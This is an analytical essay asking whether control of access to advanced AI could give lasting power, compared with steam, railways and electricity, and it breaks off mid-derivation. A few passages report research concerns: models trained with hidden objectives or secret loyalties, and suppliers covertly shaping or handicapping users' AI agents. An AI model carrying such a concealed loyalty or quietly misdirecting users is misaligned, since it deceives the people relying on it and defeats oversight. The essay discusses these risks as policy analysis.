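# Control of access to advanced AI: could it give a lasting advantage, and what do past utilities show?

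## The question and its terms

Control of access to advanced AI is the power to decide who may use the most capable AI systems, for what purposes and on what terms. Developers, governments and the owners of chips and data centres each hold some of this power, and anyone who holds it is an *access controller*. Some people expect access controllers to gain power that no earlier supplier has had. Others answer that steam, railways and electricity also became indispensable without their suppliers taking over the economy.

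Both views were expressed publicly in 2026. On 11 March Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at the asset manager BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington. He said that intelligence would become a utility like electricity or water, and that people would buy it from OpenAI "on a meter". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out that his interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, was a member of OpenAI's board. The full transcript, Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, shows that Altman was talking about supply. He said every model provider would end up selling tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers measure use. If capacity ran short, he said, either the price would rise until AI went to the rich, or society would have to ration it by central planning, which he thought almost always goes badly. He proposed flooding the market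 to avoid both.

When a clip of Altman's remark spread in late May, critics took it as a claim about power, though he wasn't making one. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* (2026) reports that they asked what would happen if a handful of companies controlled access to advanced reasoning while schools, workplaces and governments came to depend on those companies.

The August dispute began with a rumour. Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him of a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had supposedly said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". "Private" here means outside the state: in the account of Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, governments would be the only other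 actors left. (In the stock-market sense Anthropic ceased to be private in November, with what NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026) called the largest share offering in history.)

The remark is hearsay, since Baker did not claim to have heard it himself and named no witness. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* reported that Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, called the account "completely false". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's head of communications called it "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked Douglas for correcting the record, but said that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

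Douglas answered that Anthropic feared the concentration of economic power, and cited an essay Amodei had published in January, apparently *The Adolescence of Technology*. Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei had also voiced discomfort in February at how suddenly and accidentally power had become concentrated in the AI industry.

Amodei himself replied on 15 August. He rejected as a "false choice" the idea that AI must either be concentrated in a few hands through regulation or be distributed widely, though he granted that the technology's structure tends to concentrate power. According to Kahn, he added that this is very different from saying that only one or a few companies will exist. If so, he denied the idea but not that he had said the words. Two days later David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, complained that Amodei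 had not addressed Baker's account at all, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reported. So the company has denied the remark, but Amodei has not addressed it directly. Nothing below depends on whether he made it, because the possibility it describes has serious defenders and critics either way.

### How AI reaches its users

Developers train a model by having a very large number of specialised chips process data for weeks or months. Altman compared training to the roughly 22 years a person spends on education, in contrast to the second an educated adult needs to answer a physics question. Training produces what he described as a file of numbers, which are the model's *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. *Compute* usually means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. A *frontier model*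 is one of the most capable models at a given time.

Most customers use a model through *hosted access*, which means its weights stay on the supplier's computers. The customer sends text and gets text back, and the supplier charges by the amount of text, which is what Altman means by a meter. The charge also depends on the size of the model and how much reasoning it does before it answers.

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights. Anyone can download them and the developer cannot take them back, though users still need computers to run the model. Douglas argued in August that even fully open models do not fix inequality if a few rich laboratories hold the compute.

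A supplier can also release a model only to customers it chooses. DW reported in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Suppliers keep some models entirely in-house. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that companies already use models they have not released to the public.

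Access can therefore fail at several places, and different parties stand at each.

| Where access can stop | Who can stop it | Effect on a hosted model | Effect on an open-weight model already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, and governments that license their sale | The supplier cannot add capacity | The user cannot add capacity |
| Data centres | Owners of the sites and of cloud services | The service shrinks or stops | Serious only for users who rent their computers |
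| Weights | The developer | The developer can withdraw or replace the model | None |
| Accounts | The supplier of the hosted service | The user loses the model at once | None |
| Export permission | Governments | The supplier must shut out whomever the government names | Slight, since copies have already crossed the border |

Few parties operate at more than one or two of these points, although some are trying to. OpenAI buys its chips from Nvidia and AMD, but Altman said in March that it was designing its own chip for running models and that he hoped to have it in use at scale by the end of the year.

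### Leverage, and three grades of advantage

*Leverage* is the ability to change what others do by granting, pricing, shaping or refusing access. A supplier that keeps a list of vetted partners has leverage through granting access. The shortage Altman described, in which AI goes to whoever can pay, would give suppliers leverage through price. Shaping is harder to see from outside. For example, Hadshar worries that AI advisers might slightly favour the interests of the company that built them, whether by design or because nobody checked.

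Leverage also depends partly on what people believe. In *AI will be massively deflationary*, the programmer and blogger geohot (2026) complained that even Anthropic's enemies accept its marketing, and that this gives the company "way more power than they deserve". He has a point about bargaining, at least, because a customer who thinks no substitute exists will concede more than one who has looked for one.

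Whether someone has leverage and how much that leverage is worth are separate questions. People debating AI and power often conflate three very different outcomes.

*High profits* are the most modest kind of advantage. A company can earn a great deal and still be subject to others' power. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in May 2026, and investors valued the company at $965 billion. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), sorting users by nationality was impractical,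 so the company switched both models off for every customer. The government relented about three weeks later. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this use of export law as unprecedented, so lawyers may doubt that the government had the authority, but Anthropic complied. The company also seems to have made an adjusted operating profit in the quarter when the order was issued.

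*Dominance of one industry* goes further. The dominant firm can set terms for everyone who needs its product, and rivals cannot easily displace it. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, is a current example. Altman told the BlackRock audience that TSMC can do things no one else in the world can, long after the science of the transistor became common knowledge. Much of the AI industry waits for its chips, but TSMC does not have a government's powers, such as setting Taiwan's taxes or commanding its army.

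*General control* is the power to settle the main decisions of an economy or a state over the objections of everyone else in it. The forum post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* provides a usable test by defining a hegemon as an actor whose economic or political power is too great for its rivals to hold in check, even if they combine against it. Companies have come close to this within a territory. The English East India Company governed large parts of India, but it did so with soldiers and tax collectors, which a company does not acquire through successful trade alone. The post counts it among the powers that failed to achieve comparable control worldwide.

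Anyone who argues that an AI company's revenue will lead to rule over the economy has to explain how the company would get from the first of these conditions to the last. The gap is large at present. Hadshar's baseline is that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. The figure for countries is rough, since the United States is near or slightly over a quarter at market exchange rates. The claim about companies holds by a wider margin. World output is well above $100 trillion a year, so 1% is more than $1 trillion. Anthropic reportedly expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion by 2028, according to Benzinga, which is less than a fifth of that amount. Even this comparison overstates the company's share, because GDP counts only the value a firm adds, while revenue includes what it pays its suppliers.

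*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation* reports that Amodei described much faster growth in an interview, saying that trillion-dollar revenue was possible within one or two years. If that happened, one company would be close to a threshold that none has yet crossed, but it would still be far from general control.

A *durable advantage*, whatever its size, is one that persists after rivals, customers and governments have had time to respond. Rivals respond by *fast following*, which means matching the product, often soon after its release and at much lower cost. Customers can switch suppliers or build their own substitute. Governments can tax, regulate, break up or take over a supplier, and they can also pay for an alternative. Kahn, citing a *Financial Times* story with unnamed sources, reports that after the June order the British government started to assess what losing access to American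 frontier models would cost the country. The government points to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI. If such spending produces a good enough substitute, the leverage that prompted it was real but not durable.

The forum post argues that an actor becomes a hegemon only if it passes a self-sustaining threshold of power, which the post calls "escape velocity", before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and strike back. Napoleon's France and the Third Reich won at first because they moved faster than their opponents could combine, and lost once their expansion slowed and unlikely allies had time to unite. By this reasoning, a transition to far more capable AI would be much less likely to produce a hegemon if it took ten years than if it took three or four.

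### The two arguments

The argument for lasting control and the argument from utilities share the premise that AI will be an *essential input*, a good or service without which many others cannot be produced. Their conclusions about the supplier are different.

The argument for lasting control draws mainly on Hadshar and on the idea of escape velocity. Its premises are these:

1. AI will come to do many kinds of human work at once, and perhaps nearly all of them.
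2. Whoever controls the best systems can then carry out very large projects without having to recruit, pay or persuade a large workforce.
3. Once AI can do AI research, the leading developer can use it to build better AI (*recursive improvement*), so that its lead over rivals grows.
4. The leader can turn this lead into wealth, political influence or armed force before rivals, customers and governments manage to combine against it.
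5. From then on the old checks fail, because people whose labour and military service nobody needs have nothing to withhold.

The conclusion is that whoever controls access to the best AI during the critical period could gain general control and keep it. Hadshar illustrates the second premise with the number of people large undertakings have needed until now. The Manhattan Project needed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. She presents all this as a risk, not a certainty. Altman holds a version of the first premise. At the same event in March, he predicted that the cognitive capacity inside data centres might exceed the capacity outside them by late 2028, and he said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, which changes if people can no longer outwork a chip (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital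 balance*).

The argument from utilities has no single author. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Steam power, railways and electricity were essential inputs to the economies of their day.
2. Their suppliers often earned well, and some dominated an industry, but they did not gain lasting control over the economies that depended on them.
3. They did not gain it because technical knowledge spread, rivals and substitutes appeared, and governments set terms. Customers, moreover, owned the *complementary assets*, the other things that turn a technology into income, such as factories, licences and private data.
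4. AI resembles these technologies in each of the respects that mattered.

The conclusion is that suppliers of AI may become rich, and may come to dominate their own industry, without gaining durable general control.

Altman's meter is the most familiar image for this argument, and he also made part of the argument himself. He compared the discovery behind modern AI to the transistor, which was hard to find but clear to everyone once found, and predicted that the basic principles would one day fit on a T-shirt. In the same answer, he said that companies would still differ, perhaps most of all in who has the infrastructure and how much of it. He did not conclude that suppliers would be weak.

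## Why control of AI might give more power than control of a utility

Altman's comparison suggests that an AI company will sell tokens much as a power company sells electricity, by metering use and billing for it. Those who expect control of AI to give more power than control of a utility cite three differences. First, a capable enough AI system could do a customer's work, whereas electricity only powers the customer's machines. Second, the supplier could use the system to compete with its own customers. Third, the supplier can see what people use the system for, refuse to serve some of them, and alter the answers. These claims are independent of one another, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

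### Doing the work

A mill that buys electricity also needs looms, yarn and weavers. The weavers and the owner of the looms get part of the revenue from the cloth because the electricity is useless to the mill without them. If AI could replace the weavers, and the mill's managers and accountants as well, the mill would contribute less to production and the AI supplier could charge more.

Hadshar grants that older machines also shifted power, for example from landowners to factory owners, but she thinks AI is different because it might automate many kinds of work at once. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay from Oxford's economics department, argues that industrial machines took over heavy manual tasks, which humans are not especially good at, and workers moved to jobs that needed more thought. Once machines do the thinking too, he argues, there may be "no more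 rungs left on the cognitive ladder".

Hadshar notes that the world spends about half its GDP on human labour, roughly $50 trillion a year, and suggests that a similar share might one day go to AI labour. The figure gives a sense of how much money is at stake, but suppliers would earn that much only if AI labour stayed about as expensive as the people it replaces, which is unlikely unless they face little competition. If several suppliers could do the same job, the price would fall towards the cost of running the chips, and most of the gain would go to the firms that use the AI or to their customers.

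An economist would object that few jobs consist only of thinking. Even an AI system that handled every cognitive task would need premises, machinery, raw materials, licences and someone a court could hold liable. When one part of a job becomes cheap, the parts that stay scarce tend to become more valuable. If architectural drawings cost almost nothing, for instance, more people would want to build, and building crews could charge more. Hadshar accepts in a note that tasks only humans can do might become the bottleneck and push wages up.

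She replies that this might be temporary. It lasts only while people do something better than machines, and meanwhile anyone with capital could turn money directly into labour by running AI systems. The argument seems sound, but it assumes AI and robots well beyond today's, and experts have no settled view of when those will arrive. Hadshar cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about the full automation of all occupations, the same researchers gave even odds only by 2116. The two questions are similar, so the 69-year gap between the answers is a reason not to rely heavily on either date.

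There is some evidence that current systems can finish skilled work without help. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on ten exercises, each of which required it to plan and carry out a cyberattack in several stages. With its safety blocks relaxed, the model completed the exercise in 34 of 50 attempts. Companies pay specialists to do this kind of work. But the testers chose the targets and set up the exercises, and no attempt involved finding a client or answering for a mistake.

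### Entering the customer's trade

An ordinary power company can buy a mill, but it has little reason to, because selling electricity gives it no advantage at weaving and it would have to hire the same weavers as everyone else. If its electricity could do the work of any factory connected to it, including staffing the floor, ordering materials, planning production and answering customers' letters, the company would have a workforce for every trade.

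The mill owner would still have a building, a list of customers and perhaps a licence. If these were hard to reproduce, the power company would have to rent or buy them, and the owner might do better than before. Otherwise, he would have little left to sell.

If a second power company offers the same kind of current, the mill owner can ask both to bid for running his mill, and their price will fall towards what the job costs them. He then keeps most of the gain from the new current, or passes it on to people who buy cloth. A supplier that can run factories therefore has power over their owners only if it has no close rival.

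A simple calculation shows when a supplier would want to enter a trade. Suppose a job is worth 100 to the person who pays for it, and that selling AI access to the firm now doing the job brings the supplier 20. If the supplier does the job itself, it receives the whole 100 but must pay for the complementary assets it lacks, such as premises, licences, insurance and a reputation with clients. Call this cost *C*. (The cost of running the AI is the same either way, so it drops out.) Entering pays better when

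100 − *C* > 20, or in other words when *C* < 80.

This threshold is a best case for the supplier, because it assumes that the supplier wins the job at the old price and loses no business elsewhere. If entry sets off a price war and the job now fetches 70, the supplier gains only when *C* is below 50. If other customers also become worried and move purchases worth 30 to a rival supplier, the threshold falls to 20. A company that sells to every trade has many customers who might leave in this way.

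Suppose the firm doing the job spends 50 on its own staff and assets. After paying 20 for AI, it keeps 30. A supplier without rivals would charge more than 20, and could raise its price to 50, at which point the firm just breaks even. Entering would then pay only if 100 − *C* > 50, that is, if the supplier could provide the missing assets for less than the firm spends on them.

Economists call this the *single-monopoly-profit result*. The whole chain of production yields only one monopoly profit, and a monopolist that can charge the full value of its input already collects it. It has no reason to enter its customers' trade unless it is better at it than they are.

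| Supplier's cost of the missing assets | What entering earns | Better choice if selling brings 20 | Better choice if selling brings 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | Enter | Enter |
| 60 | 40 | Enter | Sell |
| 90 | 10 | Sell | Sell |

When the missing assets cost the supplier 60, it is less efficient than its customer, whose costs are 50. It still enters the customer's trade if selling access brings in only 20, because it has no other way to capture the rest of the value. A supplier's move into its customers' trades is therefore poor evidence of monopoly. The supplier may enter because competition holds down the price of access, while a true monopolist might stay out of every trade and still take most of the income.

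The result fails under several conditions. A supplier that cannot tell which customers would pay more may have to charge them all the same price, and entering their trade lets it collect the revenue it was missing. A government may cap the price of access but not the price of the finished service. Customers may respond to a high price by using less AI and more human labour, so the supplier loses sales that it would keep if it ran the business itself. Finally, a supplier may enter a customer's trade, even at a loss, to deny that customer the revenue and data it needs to build a competing model.

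AI suppliers might know more than most monopolists about what their service is worth to each customer, to the extent that they can see how customers use it. If so, they could charge each customer close to that value, and would have less reason to enter their customers' markets.

Carvalho also argues that an AI supplier can take a customer's profit without entering its trade, through what economists call *hold-up*. Once a firm has dismissed staff and rebuilt its operations around AI, the supplier can raise its price by up to what it would cost the firm to go back. He thinks the most exposed trades are those that consist of repetitive mental work, including accounting, clerical work, customer support, marketing and consulting. Carvalho recognises that a firm can escape by switching to another supplier of similar quality, and his argument assumes that the leading AI companies act together. He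 thinks this would be easier if a government limited their number and exempted them from some competition law.

So far AI companies have entered businesses close to their own. The programming tool Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August 2026, sold access to OpenAI's models, and Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI's own Codex among the products SpaceX wanted to compete with. In computer security, Anthropic sells companies Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, its most capable class of model, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Firms that test other people's security must apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos, so some may be asking a competitor for permission.

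The moves into law, finance and health are more modest. The site menu above Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists offerings for legal departments, financial services and healthcare. These look like products for people who already practise in those fields, rather than attempts to take their clients. A software company would find it hard to obtain licences, take on liability and win clients' trust, whereas a coding tool needs few assets that an AI developer lacks. The pattern fits the calculation above, although a handful of products is weak evidence for it. To displace a large part of a profession, an AI developer would need systems that can be trusted with whole cases and some way to obtain the licences.

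### Watching, refusing and shaping

An electricity meter shows how much power a customer uses but very little about why. A power company can disconnect a building, but it cannot supply the lights while withholding current from one particular machine. A supplier of hosted AI can allow some of a customer's uses and block others, as Anthropic openly did in 2026.

In early April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). By June the partners included a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). People feared at the time that AI would be able to break into software before anyone had secured it (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to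 more security teams*).

Anthropic later divided access by purpose. Quick Online Tips explains that Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model. Anyone on a paid plan can use Fable, but requests in sensitive areas of cybersecurity or biology go to a weaker model. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards, and only vetted organisations may use it.

In October Anthropic reorganised its vetting for security work into three tiers. The lowest covers defence of an organisation's own systems. The middle tier adds authorised attacks, and the highest is for the few organisations that test power grids, flight systems and payments between banks. Anthropic and the US government choose the members of the highest tier together, so they share control of access to it.

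Tests of Opus 5.5 show that the controls can allow one user to do what they block for another. Testers gave the model the same exercises and changed only the access the user was supposed to have, Help Net Security reports. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the defensive tier, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. Under the tier that permits attacks, they blocked none and 34 succeeded. Members of the programme must also generally let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse, though Anthropic temporarily exempted some organisations.

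The history of Mythos is good evidence that a supplier can monitor use and refuse it selectively, but weaker evidence that suppliers will do so for their own advantage. The restrictions cover areas where misuse could hurt many outsiders, and they became looser within six months. Anthropic now expects many companies that do defensive work to qualify and aims to answer them within a few days. Still, Anthropic wrote the criteria, and individual researchers cannot currently apply for the tier that permits attacks.

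OpenAI's dispute over Cursor was closer to an ordinary commercial refusal. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It added that its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

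The analyst firm IDC interpreted the decision differently in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), writing that it "turns model access into a competitive instrument" and would strengthen Codex. Both readings are plausible, and OpenAI would have sent the same letter under either. Fortune reported that SpaceX's AI unit had been training a model jointly with Cursor for months. OpenAI was therefore also supplying a customer that was becoming a rival developer.

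The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra. The agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company has published the details. The financial terms are also secret, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

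OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Clubic stresses that nothing confirms these guesses. If they are right, SpaceX had its own leverage at a different point in the supply of AI.

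Even the planned refusal was partial. Constantin notes that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices. The threat was therefore more to convenience and future models than to access itself. OpenAI may have used the threat to win better terms, which would count as leverage, but the episode is little evidence that one supplier can shut a well-funded customer out of its line of business.

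A defender of the utility comparison can argue more broadly that power companies can also cut people off, and that governments have often obliged them to serve everyone on published terms. Governments could impose the same duty on AI companies. In the meantime, a customer refused by one supplier can go to another or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

This works well against refusal, because the customer knows when it has been refused, but less well against shaping. Carvalho points out that a disfavoured user might struggle to discover, let alone prove, that someone had handicapped or misdirected the AI agents it relied on. Fable already passes some requests to a weaker model, for a reason Anthropic states publicly, but a supplier could use a similar mechanism without telling anyone.

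Hadshar considers a more extreme possibility, in which a developer trains systems to secretly serve one person or a small group. She says researchers have shown that models can be trained with hidden objectives, though the examples so far are basic and easy to detect. Detection should improve, and users can compare one supplier's answers with another's. That check would weaken if one company's models were so far ahead that nobody else had a system good enough to inspect them. Neither the Mythos nor the Cursor episode involved this kind of covert training. The worry is about future systems and how much people will have delegated to them by then.

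### Three accounts of the path to general control

None of this explains how a supplier would gain general control. Three accounts offer explanations, but they differ on the source of the danger.

In work first published in April 2025 and updated that December, Hadshar describes three routes to power and worries most about their combination. The first is seizing an institution, most dramatically through military AI. An official might have such systems trained to obey him instead of the law, a developer might build in a secret loyalty, or an attacker might hack many of them at once. The second is becoming rich enough to bypass institutions. The third is interfering with other people's ability to understand what is going on and organise against it.

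A seller of AI seems best placed to take the route through wealth. A company or country that grew faster than everyone else for long enough would end up with nearly all the world's resources. But the requirements in Hadshar's own notes look severe. The actor would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and not worry that factions within it might later copy its example. Sales of access alone would hardly get a company to that point, and her argument depends heavily on recursive improvement giving one developer a very large lead.

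She also gives reasons why power might stay distributed. Abilities such as persuasion may have a low upper limit, ordinary regulation may spread the gains, and people who want to seize power may hesitate to rely on AI they do not trust. She thinks extreme concentration is likely enough to be very concerning, but far from guaranteed.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, treats power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even against resistance. Concentration of power is extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The paper does not forecast whether this will happen. All three conditions are necessary. Anthropic's vetting programme, for example, might count towards the first, but it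 clearly does not disempower most people.

Their list of ways to acquire power includes control of hardware. They report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. These shares are large, but they belong to different companies that need one another.

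Stead and Hobbs also describe a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all the economic benefit because of how the market is structured. This developer is like the monopolist in the earlier example, which charges 50 and never enters a trade. If they are right, a promise to serve everyone is not enough to resolve the concern about concentration, because the price also matters.

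Carvalho's account is the darkest, and he presents it as a tail risk, meaning one that is unlikely but catastrophic. In this scenario, governments fear China and badly need economic growth, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, help to finance them, restrict competition among them and protect their secrets. Cheap capital and light regulation let these companies buy up their suppliers and customers, until much of the world economy has fallen into what he calls an "AI black hole". The companies could then withhold essential services from a disfavoured firm or a whole country, which he likens to launching a national strike.

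The later stages of his scenario do not depend on a few companies dominating AI. Elites who no longer need workers lose interest in schools and welfare, and people who cannot compete with machines stop investing in skills. Human productivity collapses, and GDP might even shrink.

He compares the risk to colonialism. He argues that earlier rounds of automation may be a poor guide, and that a better guide may be the indigenous societies that colonialism devastated by disrupting their technology and alienating them from their culture. He gives the samurai as a milder case. Their skill with the sword was little use against conscripts with modern rifles, and their position in society soon disappeared.

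The comparison with colonialism shows how quickly a group can lose its standing when its skills stop mattering. It explains less about how AI companies would gain control, because colonial powers took land with soldiers, whereas Carvalho expects a series of small adaptations that nobody designed. Some of his early examples of expansion also fit an ordinary explanation. When Amazon buys a nuclear-powered data centre, it is securing an input, as a steelmaker might by buying a coal mine, and has not absorbed any of its customers.

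Carvalho says the economic part of his scenario also requires advanced AI to remain expensive to build and dependent on proprietary knowledge. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) likewise raises the concern that concentration is the default path, because better AI has required ever larger data centres, but denies that this determines who ends up in control. Carvalho thought cheap AI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, nine days before the date on his essay. If small organisations could run equally capable systems themselves, a threat to deny service would lose its force. Even then, he expects that large profits and some political influence could go to the companies that build applications on the models. After the internet boom of the 1990s, Google, Facebook and Amazon captured the gains, rather than Cisco, which had supplied the equipment.

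## What makes an essential input profitable or powerful

Cisco's case is an example of an old puzzle about why very useful things can earn their sellers little. Tsang's *Three Ways of Looking at the Water-Diamond “Paradox”* discusses a passage in which Adam Smith wrote that "nothing is more useful than water", but that it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal.

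Economists now explain why water is cheap and diamonds are expensive by looking at the last unit sold. A household would pay nearly anything for its first few litres of water a day and very little for the last few, which go on the garden. All litres are alike, so nobody pays more for the first than for the last. Diamonds are scarce enough that even the last one sold goes to somebody willing to pay a lot for it.

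AI prices seem to follow the same pattern. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, while the numbers of models and companies running them have grown sharply. A model at that level is as capable as before, but many suppliers now offer an equivalent.

Prices have held up better where close substitutes are few. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years and that of the middle class about every 1.6 years, but finds no clear downward trend for flagship models. (A flagship of 2026 does far more than one of 2023, so a steady price still means that buyers get more for their money.)

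### The next-best option

Suppose a frontier model makes a task worth 100 to a buyer, and a free older model makes it worth 90. The buyer can get 90 without paying anyone, so the frontier supplier can charge at most 10. This holds even if the buyer would go bankrupt without any AI. If a second developer charges 3 for a model that makes the task worth 98, the buyer can net 95 by using it, so the first supplier can charge at most 5.

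The cap applies to the difference in price, so buyers can pay several times as much for a slightly better model without exceeding it. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose among many models. Closed models cost around six times as much as open ones and performed only modestly better. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, gives the average prices as $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, a difference of $1.63. If a task uses a million tokens and the better answer is worth $10 more, paying the extra $1.63 makes sense.

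Some customers chose closed models that were both more expensive than an open alternative and worse on the benchmarks, which is harder to explain. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand loyalty or poor information, but say they cannot separate these explanations. Switching costs raise the cap on the supplier's price. If moving to the free model would cost the buyer 15, the supplier can charge up to 25 instead of 10, which is the hold-up that worries Carvalho.

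These ties may be weaker than they looked in 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the text in a later snapshot of OpenRouter. But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, and its customers probably find switching easier than most. Closed models may also have kept the more valuable work. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, concludes that closed models retain pricing power where the stakes are high. It bases this partly on finding almost no relation between a model's price and how much people use it, which is weak evidence on its own because expensive models also tend to be better.

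The value of the next-best option can also depend on what other people have. In a lawsuit, for example, the older model may be worth 90 to each side while both use it, but only 40 to a side whose opponent has the frontier model. If the frontier model is worth 100 to each side when both have it, each would pay up to 60 to avoid falling behind, and the supplier could collect from both even though neither gains an advantage over the other. Financial trading, computer security and war are contests of this kind. A small lead in capability could be worth much more there than in bookkeeping, for instance.

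### Income and the power to refuse

An army that cuts off a besieged town's water takes away the litres people need most as well as those they need least. The low price of water therefore doesn't show how much the townspeople would concede to get it back.

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), which studies coercion between countries, treats power as the ability to make someone take an action they would otherwise avoid. The demand could be to pay a higher price, stop trading with a rival, hand over technology or change a policy. The target will comply only if doing so harms it less than losing access would, so the loss from a cutoff is the most that anyone can extract by threatening one.

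In the earlier example, a buyer who pays 7 for the frontier model keeps 93, and would have 90 with the free one. If the supplier refused to sell, the buyer would lose 3, so the buyer would reject any demand that left it more than 3 worse off. If the supplier raised its price to 10, it would have no leverage, because the buyer would do just as well with the free model. The supplier can take the buyer's gain of 3 as money or keep it as leverage, but not both, so a low price for AI is poor evidence that its suppliers are weak.

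It can still be better to use that gain as leverage. In a paper on whether to coerce firms or governments, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that a coercer can profit when an action is worth more to it than it costs the target. For example, dropping a rival's product might cost a customer 3 and be worth 30 to the supplier that asks for it.

The loss also depends on how many suppliers refuse at once. If only the frontier developer refuses, the buyer can still use the older model. If a government can order every developer and cloud company to cut the buyer off, the buyer has to manage without AI. So competing suppliers might earn little and have almost no leverage individually, while the government that commands them has a great deal. The US order of June 2026 went to a single company, whose customers could turn to others. An order to the whole American industry would have been a much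 more serious threat.

### What a cutoff costs

Most cases fall between losing one supplier and losing them all. A standard result in economics gives the cost of losing some suppliers of an input, and it needs three quantities:

- ω (omega) is the share of spending on the input that goes to the suppliers who refuse.
- β (beta) is the input's share of the buyer's total costs.
- σ (sigma) is how easily suppliers replace one another. If one supplier becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers shift their relative purchases by about σ%. The result requires σ to be above 1.

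When those suppliers leave, the buyer's costs rise by the factor

(1 − ω)^(−β/(σ − 1)).

The derivation has four steps.

1. Give each supplier a score equal to *a* × *p*^(1 − σ), where *p* is its price and *a* reflects how well its product suits the buyer. A higher price lowers the score because σ is above 1. With a constant σ, buyers divide their spending in proportion to these scores.
2. Let *S* be the sum of the scores. The cost of one unit of AI work, when the buyer divides its purchases as cheaply as possible, is *S*^(−1/(σ − 1)). More suppliers, or better ones, make *S* larger and the work cheaper.
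3. Suppliers who receive a share ω of spending also account for a share ω of *S*. If they leave, *S* falls to (1 − ω)*S*, and the cost of AI work rises by the factor (1 − ω)^(−1/(σ − 1)).
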